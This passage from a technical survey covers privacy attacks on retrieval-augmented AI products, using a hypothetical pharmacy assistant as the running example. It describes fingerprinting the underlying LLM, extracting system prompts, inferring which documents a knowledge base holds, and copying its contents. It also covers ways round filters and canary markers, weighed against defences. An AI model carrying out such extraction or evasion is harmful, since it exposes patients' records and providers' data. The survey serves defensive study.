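The 95.3% figure applies to LLMs in the classifier's training data. For LLMs added later, accuracy was 81.2%, and tests by other researchers produced much lower figures. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, tested LLMmap with 27 newer candidates and 18 system prompts, most of them long and realistic. It identified the right LLM 36.6% of the time. Accuracy was 57.4% when its reference answers came from a variety of system prompts and there were only 12 candidates. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested LLMmap on a different task, tracing modified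 LLMs to their parent models, and LLMmap's first guess was right for five of 22.

Li and colleagues' explanation for the drop is convincing, even though they had a rival method to promote. LLMmap sends the same questions to every product, including some that are likely to be refused. A filter for off-topic questions flagged 133 of 144 attempts.

Their own method, AdaptPrint, asks questions that suit the product. For the pharmacy, one might ask how to choose between two painkillers for someone with several conditions. The attacker then compares the product's answer with the candidates' answers in three ways:

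- by giving each candidate the same question
- by giving each candidate the first part of the product's answer and comparing its continuation with the rest
- by asking the product and the candidates a follow-up question about the answer.

The second comparison helps because the product's own words partly reflect its hidden system prompt. The attacker only needs to find the LLM that would most naturally finish the text, without reconstructing that prompt.

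AdaptPrint identified the right LLM 80.6% of the time and had it among its top five guesses 92.1% of the time. It identified at least eight of the 12 target LLMs under each of the 18 system prompts. Only two of those prompts used a retrieval template, so the evidence for products like the pharmacy assistant is limited. In a smaller test, it traced two fine-tuned models back to the original Llama model in eight of 12 attempts.

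More accurate methods are likely to follow. *SetPrint* (2026), published in November, compares how a set of answers changes together instead of judging each answer separately. It scored higher than the other training-free, text-only methods in the comparison.

### Can a provider disguise its LLM?

Pasquini and colleagues tested a defence that detects answers that name a model or contain typical refusal phrases, and replaces them with a fixed reply or one from a randomly chosen LLM. This cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. But attackers can switch to other questions, and a filter like this would rarely interfere with AdaptPrint, whose questions resemble ordinary customer enquiries.

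Switching to a different LLM gives only temporary protection. Li and colleagues estimate that identifying an LLM costs about $0.044, so an attacker could easily repeat the test every week. Sending different questions to different LLMs might work better, because the attacker would see a mixture of fingerprints. AdaptPrint assumes that the LLM stays the same during a test, and Li and colleagues leave such routing to future research.

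A provider might also make its LLM look like another one. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) warns that providers could fake fingerprints to charge for an expensive model while serving a cheaper one. The same technique could in principle hide an LLM's identity from attackers, but it would also prevent honest customers from checking that they got the model they paid for.

### System prompts

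System prompts are more directly exposed than retrievers or LLMs. The software puts the provider's instructions in the same prompt as the customer's question, so the LLM can repeat them word for word. The provider can tell it not to, but this protection works only when the LLM follows that instruction.

An attacker can try many times. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 60 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

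1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The attacker must then decide whether the text is genuine, since an LLM can invent plausible instructions. If differently worded attempts in separate conversations produce the same long passage, the passage is probably genuine.

Some system prompts are already public. Li and colleagues took ten of their system prompts from public collections on GitHub, including one called The Big Prompt Library. OpenWebUI's default instructions, which are also public, require the LLM to answer from the supplied context and to explain when it is relying on its own knowledge instead. An attacker who extracted a prompt like that from the pharmacy assistant would no longer need statistical tests to determine whether it used retrieval.

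Customers can also infer what the instructions require without seeing the text. If the assistant always recommends a pharmacist and never names a dose, its system prompt probably contains those instructions.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it for security. The pharmacy should therefore keep passwords out of the prompt. If only pharmacists may read the staff guidance, the software should check who is asking before it searches. An instruction such as "don't show this to customers" is not enough, because the LLM already has the text and could still reveal it.

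The pharmacy could rewrite a leaked prompt in minutes. This would help if, for example, the old prompt mentioned an upcoming promotion and the new one left it out. But anyone who had extracted the old prompt could try the same method on the new one.

### Log-probabilities and reasoning text

Log-probabilities are easier to keep secret, because a provider can leave them out without changing its answers. The attacker then loses a direct measure of the LLM's confidence.

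Attackers can often manage without the LLM's raw scores or log-probabilities. Pasquini and colleagues note that LLMmap needs only eight text answers, while another method from the same period needed the LLM's raw scores for 300 random questions. Jiang and colleagues also detected retrieval more accurately using text. When both the LLM and the knowledge base were unknown, their log-probability classifier was right about 56% of the time on average, compared with 81% for comparing answers.

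Attackers can also calculate log-probabilities themselves if the product uses an open-weight LLM. Li and colleagues had four such LLMs score one another's answers, and each generally gave its own answers the highest probabilities. An attacker who had identified the pharmacy's LLM could download a copy and score the assistant's answers this way. The results wouldn't be exact, because the copy wouldn't have the pharmacy's system prompt or retrieved chunks.

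Reasoning text can reveal much more than log-probabilities do. Before answering a customer who wants codeine, the pharmacy's LLM might write that section 4 of the staff guidance advises refusing the sale. Anyone who saw this would learn that the assistant uses retrieval, which document it found and part of its contents.

Withholding the reasoning closes that route, although the bill or response time may still reveal roughly how long it was. An attacker could ask the LLM to explain how it reached its answer, but would struggle to tell whether the explanation matched the hidden reasoning. The provider still has to check the answer, because it may repeat the advice from section 4.

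## Can the presence of a single document be hidden?

A product can reveal that it has a document without quoting it. Suppose someone with a copy of last month's recall notice asks a pharmacy's AI assistant 30 detailed questions about it, and 27 of the answers are right. The notice is probably in the knowledge base, even if none of the answers repeats a sentence from it.

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a document tests whether it is in a knowledge base or an LLM's training data. Its presence is probably harder to hide in a knowledge base. One document usually has little effect on an LLM trained on an enormous amount of text, but *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) points out that retrieval puts the document itself into the prompt.

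### What presence alone can reveal

Confirming that a document is in the collection can do harm even if the attacker already has the document, depending on what the collection is for. Suppose the pharmacy chain runs an addiction clinic whose assistant searches patient records, and an employer has obtained a doctor's referral letter about an employee. The letter shows only that the doctor suggested treatment, but its presence in the clinic's collection suggests that the clinic took the case on.

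*Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives patient records and contracts as examples of documents whose presence can be confidential. A wholesaler with a leaked draft of a rival's unreleased contract could learn that the draft was in the pharmacy's files, but not whether anyone had signed it.

### The Interrogation Attack

The first published methods for detecting a document were crude. One 2024 method was to show the product a passage, ask whether it was in the LLM's context, and accept the yes-or-no answer. Others involved asking the product to finish half a document or fill in missing words. When Naseh and colleagues retested the yes-or-no method, it was right only 52% to 55% of the time with three LLMs, but 73% to 81% with Llama 3.1. A filter built on GPT-4o also flagged all of the method's queries.

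Naseh and colleagues designed the Interrogation Attack to look like normal use:

1. An LLM reads the target document and writes a one-line description of its subject and 30 yes-or-no questions about its details.
2. A second LLM, which also receives the document, produces an answer key.
3. The attacker sends the product each question with the description, which helps the retriever find the document if it is there.
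4. The attacker compares the product's answers with the key.

The score for the document is

S = (correct answers − λ × "I don't know" answers) / number of questions

The penalty λ reflects the idea that a failure to answer is better evidence that the document is absent than a wrong answer is. With λ = 0.5, a product that gets 27 questions right and says "I don't know" twice scores (27 − 1)/30, or 0.87. One that gets nine right and says "I don't know" 18 times scores zero. To choose a threshold, the attacker runs the same test on similar documents that aren't in the collection.

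Naseh and colleagues tried the attack on three collections of medical and scientific papers. For each collection, they tested 1,000 documents that were present and 1,000 that were absent. The present document scored higher in 93% to 99.5% of random pairs of one present and one absent document, depending on the LLM and the collection. The GPT-4o filter flagged only 1.2% of the attack's questions, and testing a document cost less than $0.02.

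However, an attacker who wants to act on the result needs few false positives. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of absent documents, the attack caught between 26% and 91% of those present. If an insurer tested 1,000 referral letters, of which 20 were in the clinic's collection, it would get about ten false alarms. With a 91% detection rate, it would also get 18 correct hits, so 65% of its accusations would be right. That share would fall to 35% with a 26% detection rate, which would give five correct hits.

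Many of the errors occurred because the product could answer the questions without the document. In one case, Llama 3.1 got 23 of 30 right with no retrieval, probably because it had learned the subject in training. In others, the retriever found a different document containing the same facts. This overlap would probably cause more errors in practice, because the researchers had removed near-duplicates of the absent documents from the collections. If the pharmacy had six ibuprofen leaflets that all gave the same warnings, and only five were in the collection, the attack would struggle to tell which five.

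The attack also needs documents long and specific enough to supply 30 distinct questions, so it wouldn't work on a three-line note. However, the test documents were published papers, which an LLM may have seen in training. It is unlikely to have seen a private letter, so correct answers about one would be stronger evidence that the letter is in the knowledge base.

### Attacks from 2026

Two attacks published in May 2026 address different weaknesses of the Interrogation Attack.

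Nguyen and colleagues' attack, MEntA, reduces the number of questions to five. It asks open questions, splits each answer into claims, and uses a language model to check whether the target document supports any of them. Earlier attacks often measured how similar an answer was to the document, but as *Retrieved But Not Reliable* notes, similarity doesn't directly show whether the document is in the knowledge base. An answer can share the document's subject without drawing on it, or draw on it in different words. For example, if the document gives a dose of 500 mg twice daily and the answer gives 1 g per day, the document still supports the claim.

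Guan and colleagues kept the number of questions high, at 28 by default, but made them harder to guess. Their attack, E-MIA, uses an exam of fill-in-the-blank, single-choice, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Someone guessing gets half the true-or-false questions right, but is very unlikely to fill in the batch number from a recall notice correctly.

All three studies used the same three public collections, though with different retrievers and partly different LLMs.

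| Attack | Questions per document | Present documents caught, with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Interrogation Attack | 30 | 26 to 91% |
| MEntA | 5 | 31 to 91% |
| E-MIA | 28 | 91 to 99.8% |

MEntA's main advance is therefore that it needs fewer questions, rather than that it is more accurate. Nguyen and colleagues report that the Interrogation Attack detected almost no documents at this false-positive rate, but they allowed it only five questions. Five yes-or-no questions produce very few possible scores, and if more than 1% of absent documents get a perfect score, no threshold can meet the 1% target.

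In a control experiment that used MEntA's questions with retrieval switched off, the attack did no better than chance. Its evidence must therefore have come from the retrieved text, not from the description of the document in each question.

E-MIA's results are the most worrying for providers. Rewriting both the questions and the answers lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, to 98.8%. Three filters for malicious input let through at least 99.7% of its questions, which would look to a provider much like those of a student revising for an exam.

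### Hiding a document when a question comes too close

Even if the questions look innocent, a provider can check how similar they are to the chunks in the collection. A question written to test for one document is usually much closer to that document than to anything else, while an ordinary question about ibuprofen is fairly similar to many chunks.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, built a defence called Mirabel on this difference. For each question, the software calculates the similarity to all n items in the collection and sets aside the highest value. It takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rest, and estimates how high the top value should be if nothing unusual is going on. The threshold is

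τ = μ + σ√(2 ln n) + cσ / √(2 ln n)

where c is 2.97 for a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. If the pharmacy's 10,000 chunks had a mean similarity of 0.30 to a question, with a standard deviation of 0.08, the threshold would be about 0.70. A question with a similarity of 0.85 to the recall notice would exceed it.

Mirabel responds to such a question by removing the recall notice from the results and letting the LLM answer from the remaining chunks. It doesn't refuse, because a refusal could itself reveal that the notice is there. In Choi and colleagues' tests, this method reduced the Interrogation Attack's average accuracy from about 85% to 53%, close to guessing.

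Researchers disagree about how much hiding a document's presence harms normal users. Choi and colleagues tested this with 200 questions from each of two general-knowledge sets, using Wikipedia as the collection and k = 5. Correct answers fell from 73% to 70% on one set and from 27% to 25% on the other. The share of questions for which the retriever found a passage containing the answer fell by five to six percentage points. Removing one passage did little harm because Wikipedia often repeats a fact on several pages.

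Nguyen and colleagues tested Mirabel on the specialised collections and got much worse results.

| Collection | MEntA questions flagged | Ordinary questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (nutrition and medicine) | 74% | 60% |
| SCIDOCS (scientific papers) | 99% | 88% |
| TREC-COVID (COVID-19 research) | 45% | 52% |

Nguyen and colleagues found that, on TREC-COVID, Mirabel flagged ordinary questions more often than it flagged the attack. They had a rival attack to promote, but Choi and colleagues' own results also show frequent false alarms. In one of Choi and colleagues' tests on NFCorpus, Mirabel caught every query from the attack that supplies half a document, but 24% of its alarms were false.

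The likely reason is that in a specialised collection, one document is often the best answer to a question. Mirabel removes only the closest match, so Nguyen and colleagues overstate the harm when they describe false alarms as if they would block users. But losing that document can still matter. A customer who asked whether their batch of tablets was affected might get an answer based on everything except the recall notice.

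Other defences have similar problems. *DCMI* proposes reducing retrieved documents to short statements of fact before the LLM sees them. Removing the exact wording should hinder attacks that look for copied text, but probably not attacks that question the system about the facts. In Choi and colleagues' tests, adding random noise to the answers reduced accuracy far more than Mirabel did.

Naseh and colleagues explain why there is unlikely to be an easy way to hide a document's presence. A product would have to give equally good answers about documents it has and documents it lacks. It can do that by answering badly about the documents it has, which defeats the purpose of retrieval, or by answering well about the ones it lacks, in which case it hardly needs retrieval. The addiction clinic would be safer excluding patient letters from any collection that outsiders can query.

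Research on these defences is also less rigorous than their reported success suggests. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, reviewed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems and found only 11 in which an attacker could ask several questions and adapt them to earlier answers. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls for standard tests that fix the number of questions and report results at low false-positive rates. A newer benchmark, *Mind the Hook* (2026), includes a membership attack but tests it on only ten documents present in each collection, so each document changes the detection rate by ten percentage points.

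### Audits by document owners

Someone with a legitimate complaint can use the same technique. A patient might want to know whether a company has put their messages in a knowledge base, and a publisher might suspect that a rival is using its compendium without a licence. *ImageAuditor* (2026), which extends membership inference to collections of images, presents its attack as an auditing tool.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed *S-RAG* for people who want to check whether a product's knowledge base contains their own data. The auditor splits a text in half, asks the product to continue from the first half, and records how much probability it gives to the hardest words to predict in the second. Those words should be much easier to predict if the product has retrieved the original. To learn which pattern of probabilities indicates that a text is in the knowledge base, the auditor builds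 a separate RAG system with known contents and trains a classifier on its responses.

On a set of conversations between patients and doctors, the audit was right 94% of the time with Llama 3 and 96% with GPT-4o. On travel posts from Reddit, it was right 86% of the time with either model. The audit needs log-probabilities, so a provider can stop it by not returning them. The exam-style attacks need only the text of the answers, so they would suit an owner better.

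Even an accurate audit may not prove copying. The pharmacy's knowledge base may contain a warning that also appears in the compendium, but the pharmacy may have got it from a public leaflet.

### Marks that show where a text came from

An owner can strengthen the evidence by adding a watermark to the collection before releasing it. The watermark works like the canary documents that testers planted on the open web, except that the owner places it in a collection that others might copy.

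A method called WARD marks documents through their wording. *Making Theft Useless* (2026) describes it as using an LLM to paraphrase the documents so that they favour words from a secret list. If a suspect product's answers favour those words more than chance would explain, the product has probably used the marked text. A copier can weaken this evidence by paraphrasing everything again.

Marks made of facts should survive paraphrasing better. RAG-WM adds invented relationships between entities, and the owner later asks about them. *SentinelRAG* (2026) argues that false facts about real entities contaminate answers to ordinary questions. In a drug compendium, an invented interaction between two real medicines could be dangerous. SentinelRAG invents the entities too, such as a drug called Xylophine-9, which no customer would have reason to ask about.

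The owner then needs to show that the matches aren't luck. Suppose the publisher plants 20 such facts, and a product that has never had access to the compendium has a 1% chance of reproducing each one. If the guesses are independent, the chance of five or more matches is about one in 730,000.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Copyright Protection for Knowledge Bases of Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, avoid false statements by marking the reasoning rather than the answer. For each test question, they write two explanations that lead to the same correct answer and link one of them to a secret phrase. The owner asks the question with and without the phrase, then uses a statistical test to check whether the phrase makes the linked explanation appear more often. This keeps the answers accurate, but a provider that shows only short answers might hide the mark along with the reasoning.

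Marks don't prevent copying, and an owner can't query a product that a thief uses only in private. Marks also don't show how much protected text reaches users. Of the 15 papers that Liu and colleagues found directly about copyright or ownership, 11 mainly measured whether an owner could detect use of a collection, and none mainly measured whether the product reproduced protected wording.

### Secrecy that also defeats the owner

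If a defence made a product respond identically whether or not a document was present, neither an attacker nor the document's owner could detect the document from the responses. The software can't distinguish an owner's audit from an attack, because both send the same questions. A clinic could install Mirabel to protect its patients, but a company that had copied the compendium could also install it to avoid detection.

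Mirabel might even hide a planted fact. Xylophine-9 appears in only one document, so a question about it would be unusually close to that one, and the software would probably remove that document before the LLM answered.

The conflict is less severe for a whole collection than for a single document. WARD adds up slight preferences in wording across many documents, so the publisher could gather evidence by asking ordinary questions about common medicines. A provider could then hide from anyone asking whether it had a particular letter, while still leaving detectable traces of 10,000 copied entries.

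A patient or publisher could instead ask an independent auditor to search the knowledge base directly. The provider could then hide from its customers whether a document is included, while people with a right to know could still find out. But the provider would have to cooperate, and a company that had copied the compendium would probably refuse unless a court ordered it to.

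## Can the contents be hidden from people who may ask questions?

A customer who asks the pharmacy assistant about ibuprofen is supposed to learn something from its documents, so the pharmacy can't keep them completely secret. The important question is how much of them someone can recover by asking many questions, which is called knowledge extraction.

Contents can also leak by accident. *RAG Security and Privacy* gives the example of a medical assistant that is asked about the side effects of radiotherapy and includes an identifiable patient's details in its answer, because the retriever picked a confidential file.

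### Copying the text and learning what it says

An attacker may want a document's exact wording or only its substance. A rival needs the wording to republish the compendium, but a paraphrase is enough for a customer who wants to know when pharmacists refuse to sell codeine.

Researchers often measure copying with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They compare the texts' embeddings to measure how much of the substance leaked.

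An attacker can learn from many documents while copying hardly any. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) tested RAGCrawler, an attack that uses natural questions, on five collections of 1,000 documents each. After 1,000 questions, the useful answers it obtained had drawn on 38% to 84% of the documents, depending on the collection, but it had copied at most 1% of them closely enough to reach a ROUGE-L score of 0.5. A provider that looked only for copied passages would have missed almost all of this extraction.

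Those coverage figures are an upper limit on what the attacker learned, because a document counts as covered once the product retrieves it for a useful answer, even if the answer includes only one fact from it.

In *Silent Leaks*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested whether paraphrased knowledge is worth stealing. They used their own attack, IKEA, to put 512 natural questions to a product with a knowledge base about Pokémon, then built a substitute from the answers. The substitute got 43% of multiple-choice questions right, even though the original product had a filter for malicious questions. When they tried two attacks that demand exact copies, the filter blocked every query, and the resulting substitutes got no questions right.

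### Reaching new chunks and getting the model to reveal them

*External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides extraction into two problems. The attacker has to make the retriever return chunks they haven't seen, and then make the LLM disclose their contents.

An attacker who wants exact copies therefore includes in each message some text to steer the search and an instruction to repeat whatever the search finds. The attacker can reuse the instruction but has to change the steering text, or the search will keep returning the same chunks.

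In early attacks, the steering text came from random web pages. Adaptive attacks instead use previous answers to choose the next query. *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) automated this with an open-source LLM and aimed to cover the whole knowledge base. *ALDEN* (2026) uses active learning, a technique for choosing the most informative next question, but needs a dedicated graphics processor to prepare each query.

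He et al. found that searching as far as possible from everything already recovered did worse than querying with random text. Most of the space of possible embeddings contains no documents, so a query that moves away from the known chunks usually moves away from the unknown ones too. The retriever still returns its top-k chunks, which are often ones the attacker already has.

Their own attack, SECRET, starts by sending random natural text until it finds a new document. It then mixes part of that document with unrelated text to find similar documents. When this stops producing anything new, it goes back to random text. If the pharmacy assistant revealed a leaflet about ibuprofen, the attacker would look for leaflets about other painkillers before moving on to eye drops.

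SECRET also adapts the instruction to copy. One LLM rewrites the instruction and another scores the product's responses until a version works. This took fewer than 16 queries on average against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

He and colleagues tested the SECRET attack on products built with four LLMs, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. Each product had 1,000 medical conversations, retrieved ten at a time, and a system prompt that discouraged disclosing them. After 300 queries, SECRET had copied 34% to 49% of the conversations. The five other attacks tested copied none from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o mini, and at most 18% from the other two. A sentence in the system prompt can therefore stop a crude attack but not one that adapts to it. These LLMs are now old, and newer ones may be harder to attack this way.

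The IKEA attack works without telling the LLM to copy text. Its questions look like those of an interested customer, so the LLM is less likely to refuse them. The attacker starts with a keyword for the subject, such as "medicines", and generates related concepts to ask about. If the product can't answer a question, the attacker becomes less likely to choose similar concepts. If it can, the attacker picks a new concept close to the answer but far from the question, which moves the search into neighbouring material.

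### Comparing attacks under the same conditions

Researchers had tested these attacks with different LLMs, retrievers, documents and measures, which made the results hard to compare. Qi, Sahu and colleagues ran six attacks against four defences in a common setup for *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, published at the KDD conference in August 2026. The four datasets were medical conversations, emails from the energy company Enron, Harry Potter text and encyclopedia entries about Pokémon.

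Three of the attacks choose their steering text largely at random, while the other three, DGEA, CopyBreak and IKEA, adapt theirs. DGEA picks a point in the embedding space far from everything recovered so far, then builds a string of tokens whose embedding lies near that point. CopyBreak alternates between exploring new subjects and writing plausible continuations of recovered passages.

The defences work at different stages:

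- an LLM rejects questions that seem intended to extract documents
- the retriever discards chunks below a minimum similarity to the question
- the system prompt tells the LLM not to reveal raw or private text
- the prompt tells the LLM to summarise only what the answer needs.

To measure how well an attack explores a collection, Qi and colleagues used this ratio:

retrieval score = distinct target chunks reached / all chunks retrieved

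The score's denominator includes repeats. If 100 questions retrieve five chunks each, and 150 of those 500 are distinct target chunks, the score is 30%. The score measures efficiency, not the share of the collection recovered. In the pharmacy's collection, 150 chunks would be only 1.5% of the total.

The scores below are averages over the four datasets.

| Attack | No defence | Minimum similarity |
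|---|---|---|
| Random text | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| Random tokens | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| Random embeddings | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| CopyBreak | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| DGEA | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| IKEA | 24.5% | 31.3% |

IKEA's score probably rose because of how it is calculated, not because the defence helped the attacker. The score is the number of distinct chunks retrieved divided by the total number retrieved, and a similarity threshold can reduce the total by a larger proportion. Suppose an attack retrieves 500 chunks, of which 120 are distinct, for a score of 24%. If a threshold cuts the total to 300 and the distinct chunks to 93, the score rises to 31%, although the attacker has reached 27 fewer distinct chunks. In separate tests on Chinese and Vietnamese medical collections, the threshold lowered IKEA's score by about two percentage points.

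DGEA did worse under the threshold because its strings of tokens don't resemble natural text. Their similarity to the retrieved chunks was mostly around 0.2, compared with about 0.4 for IKEA's questions.

DGEA also needs the same embedding model as the product. Qi and colleagues tried three embedding models for the attacker and the same three for the product, in every combination. DGEA's score dropped sharply when the two differed, while IKEA's and CopyBreak's barely changed. Keeping the retriever secret would therefore hinder DGEA, at least until someone fingerprinted the retriever, but would do little against IKEA.

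IKEA's weakness is that it rarely produces exact text. On the Vietnamese collection, word overlap with the retrieved chunks was 99% for responses to DGEA and 2% for responses to IKEA. The instruction to summarise reduced DGEA's overlap to 13%. The question filter stopped most of the other attacks but was ineffective against IKEA.

Wang and colleagues had ranked the two attacks in the opposite order. On medical conversations without a defence, they reported an efficiency of 87% for IKEA and 41% for DGEA. Their product reranked 16 candidates and kept only four, which may explain part of the disagreement. With 256 questions and four chunks each, even a perfect score would have covered only 1,024 chunks, or about 1% of a dataset with more than 100,000 conversations, so neither figure is a share of the knowledge base.

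Attackers can also improve on the benchmark's versions of these attacks. All six did better when Qi and colleagues made each new query differ from the earlier queries as well as from the recovered text. Without a defence, IKEA's score rose from 24.5% to 35.5%.

### What it takes to copy half a collection

SNAPRAG, which Coşğun and colleagues published in November 2026, aims for exact copies with as few queries as possible. The attacker takes a chunk that the product has already revealed and replaces some of its tokens, guided by an embedding model on their own computer. The attacker creates up to six variants of each chunk, at different distances from the original, and sends the most distant first. Each variant must also differ from the previous ones.

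Unlike DGEA, SNAPRAG doesn't need the product's own embedding model. In the tests, the attacker's model was different from that of every product.

| Collection of 1,000 documents | Chunks per query | Queries to copy half | Copied by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical passages | 3 | 997 | 69.7% |
| Wikipedia | 5 | 942 | 68.5% |
| Mixed subjects | 5 | 453 | 79.3% |
| COVID-19 research | 10 | 219 | 92.1% |
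| Scientific papers | 10 | 208 | 96.9% |

The attacker could send 2,000 queries to each of the first three products and 1,000 to each of the others. The next-best attack needed 1.2 to 2 times as many queries as the best one to copy half of a collection.

Copying half a collection took roughly a day on two graphics processors. Coşğun and colleagues estimated that using the product's LLM up to that point would cost $7 to $12 with GPT-6 Sol and $33 to $60 with GPT-6 Astra, at October 2026 prices. If the pharmacy assistant were free to use, the pharmacy would pay this cost.

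The main limitation is that the products used small open-weight LLMs with no more than eight billion parameters. The researchers applied newer LLMs' prices to the recorded token counts, but this doesn't show that those LLMs would reveal the documents as readily.

### How many questions would the pharmacy's collection take?

At five chunks a question, reaching all 10,000 of the pharmacy's chunks would take at least 2,000 questions. If each question drew its five chunks at random, the expected share reached after q questions would be

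1 − (1 − 5/10,000)^q

This gives about 63% after 2,000 questions and 95% after 6,000. Later questions add less because they increasingly return chunks the attacker already has.

Real attacks have copied much less than random draws would have reached. SECRET's 300 queries retrieved ten documents each, or 3,000 counting repeats, from a collection of 1,000. That is the same ratio as 6,000 questions to the pharmacy, so random draws would have reached 95% of the collection, but SECRET copied 34% to 49%. After 100 queries, it had copied 19% to 30%, while random draws would have reached 63%. To copy half of each collection, SNAPRAG needed three to seven times as many queries as random draws would have needed to reach half.

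The gap arises partly because the LLM sometimes refuses or changes the text, but SECRET got few refusals. The larger reason is probably that retrievers return some chunks more often than others. A general leaflet about pain relief is fairly similar to hundreds of questions, while a note about one discontinued inhaler may reach the top five only when someone asks about that inhaler.

Suppose half of the pharmacy's chunks receive 90% of the retrievals. After 2,000 questions, the attacker would reach about 83% of the popular half but only 18% of the rest, or 51% overall. After 6,000 questions, the total would be 72% instead of 95%.

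If the three-to-seven range also held for the pharmacy's 10,000 chunks, copying half of them would take between 4,000 and 9,500 queries. This estimate is rough because SNAPRAG's collections were a tenth the size.

A rate limit slows an attacker down but doesn't reduce the number of questions they need to ask. At 50 questions a day, one account would take 120 days to ask 6,000 questions, while someone with 20 accounts could finish in six. Few honest customers would reach such a limit, and the delay still gives the provider time to notice the attack. It also means that a copy of a frequently updated catalogue would be out of date before it was complete.

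Rate limits do little to protect a single valuable document. If the staff guidance on codeine fills 20 chunks, a user could in principle retrieve all of it with four well-chosen questions.

### What the defences cost honest users

Most defences against extraction either leave a lot of the contents exposed or make the product noticeably worse.

| Defence | Effect on extraction | Cost to honest users |
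|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold (He and colleagues) | SECRET still copied 24.6% in 100 queries | Loses about half of the relevant documents |
| Rephrasing chunks before the LLM sees them (He and colleagues) | Share copied in 300 queries fell from 45.5% to 36.7% | Answers beat the undefended product's in 37% of comparisons, where 50% would be equal |
| Summarising chunks before the LLM sees them (He and colleagues) | Share copied fell from 45.5% to zero | Answers beat the undefended product's in 20% of comparisons |
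| Detector for malicious prompts (He and colleagues) | Caught the prompts written for two of four LLMs | Flagged 96.1% of complex but harmless prompts |
| Hidden markers in chunks (Xie and colleagues) | Copying fell to about 4% of the undefended level | Wrongly stopped 0.08 to 0.15% of answers and needed 1.9 times the computation |

The zero result for summarising overstates the protection it gives, because He et al. counted a document as copied only if the attacker's version was almost identical, and a summary rarely is. The summaries still had an average semantic similarity of 0.91 to the originals. Xie et al. used a looser definition of copying and found that about two-thirds of the leakage remained after summarising.

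A higher similarity threshold can protect the contents, but it also makes ordinary retrieval worse. In Qi and colleagues' tests, a minimum similarity of 0.5 or 0.7 reduced nearly every attack's retrieval score almost to zero, but it also greatly reduced the share of relevant documents that the retriever found for ordinary questions.

General safety filters seem poorly suited to the problem. Coşğun and colleagues added Llama Guard 3, an LLM that checks for harmful content, to all five of their products. It blocked 41% of SNAPRAG's queries on the Wikipedia collection, but the attacker still copied 51% of the documents. On the two collections where SNAPRAG did best, the filter made almost no difference.

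The categories the filter assigned suggest that it often reacted to the subject of the retrieved text. It classified half of the blocked Wikipedia queries as hate, and 80% of the unsafe queries on the biomedical collection as specialised advice. A pharmacy using this filter might block honest questions about medicines while letting most of an extraction attack through.

Rewriting the documents in advance avoids slowing down each answer. Qi and colleagues tested SAGE, which replaces the whole collection with a rewritten version. It gave better protection than the instructions to summarise or withhold text, but they estimated that rewriting 517,000 Enron emails would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days. At their estimated costs per document, the pharmacy would pay only about $12 to $120 for 10,000 chunks. The bigger worry would be that rewriting could introduce errors, such as a wrong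 dose in a leaflet.

*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had the best results against copying. Its defence, CanaryRAG, inserts random strings into the retrieved chunks. An ordinary answer would not normally include them, so the software stops the answer if one appears, treating it as a sign that the LLM is copying its sources.

An attacker who knows about the markers can tell the LLM to leave them out or to disguise its output. CanaryRAG therefore runs a parallel copy of the query with an added request to print the markers. If they don't appear, something in the user's message has probably suppressed them, and the software raises an alarm. This second run raised detection from 52% to 94% against one evasion technique and from 23% to 96% against another.

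In tests on three products, attackers copied 50% to 97% of the chunks without a defence and 0.2% to 8.8% with CanaryRAG. Those figures assume the provider lets the attacker continue after an alarm. If it blocked the account instead, an attacker who needed hundreds of queries would probably not copy much unless they could reliably evade the markers. False alarms would stop at most 15 in every 10,000 answers to legitimate questions. The second run doubles some of the work but barely delays the answer.

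CanaryRAG looks for copying, which is a serious weakness because IKEA and RAGCrawler get ordinary answers in the LLM's own words, and these needn't contain any markers. Xie and colleagues exclude such attacks from their tests, arguing that asking for individual facts is a very inefficient way to reconstruct a collection. That argument is reasonable if the attacker wants a faithful copy, but less reassuring for a provider that needs to keep only a few rules or prices secret.

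### Why useful answers allow reconstruction

A paraphrasing attacker is hard to stop because each answer may be one the provider wants to give, and the harm comes from the answers accumulating. The computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved a general result about this kind of accumulation in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003).

They considered a database with one secret yes-or-no value for each of n people. A user can choose any group and ask how many of its members have a "yes", and the database adds some error to each count. Without the error, two questions can reveal one person's value. If 212 of an addiction clinic's 500 patients take methadone, and the count excluding one patient is 211, that patient takes methadone.

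Adding small errors to the answers prevents this simple subtraction, but it doesn't stop an attacker who combines many answers. Dinur and Nissim showed that if the errors are much smaller than √n, where n is the number of people in the database, an attacker can efficiently reconstruct almost the entire database. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, so an attacker could eventually recover nearly everyone's data from counts that are always within a few units of the truth. To prevent this, the database has to give less accurate answers or answer fewer questions.

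The theorem is about counts, so it can't be used to work out how many questions it would take to reconstruct the pharmacy's guidance. But the same tension exists in RAG, and is perhaps sharper there, because an answer based on five chunks can reveal a lot about each one. Xie and colleagues accept that some disclosure is inevitable when a product needs the information to function. They advise against putting highly confidential material, such as trade-secret algorithms, into any RAG system.

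### Differential privacy

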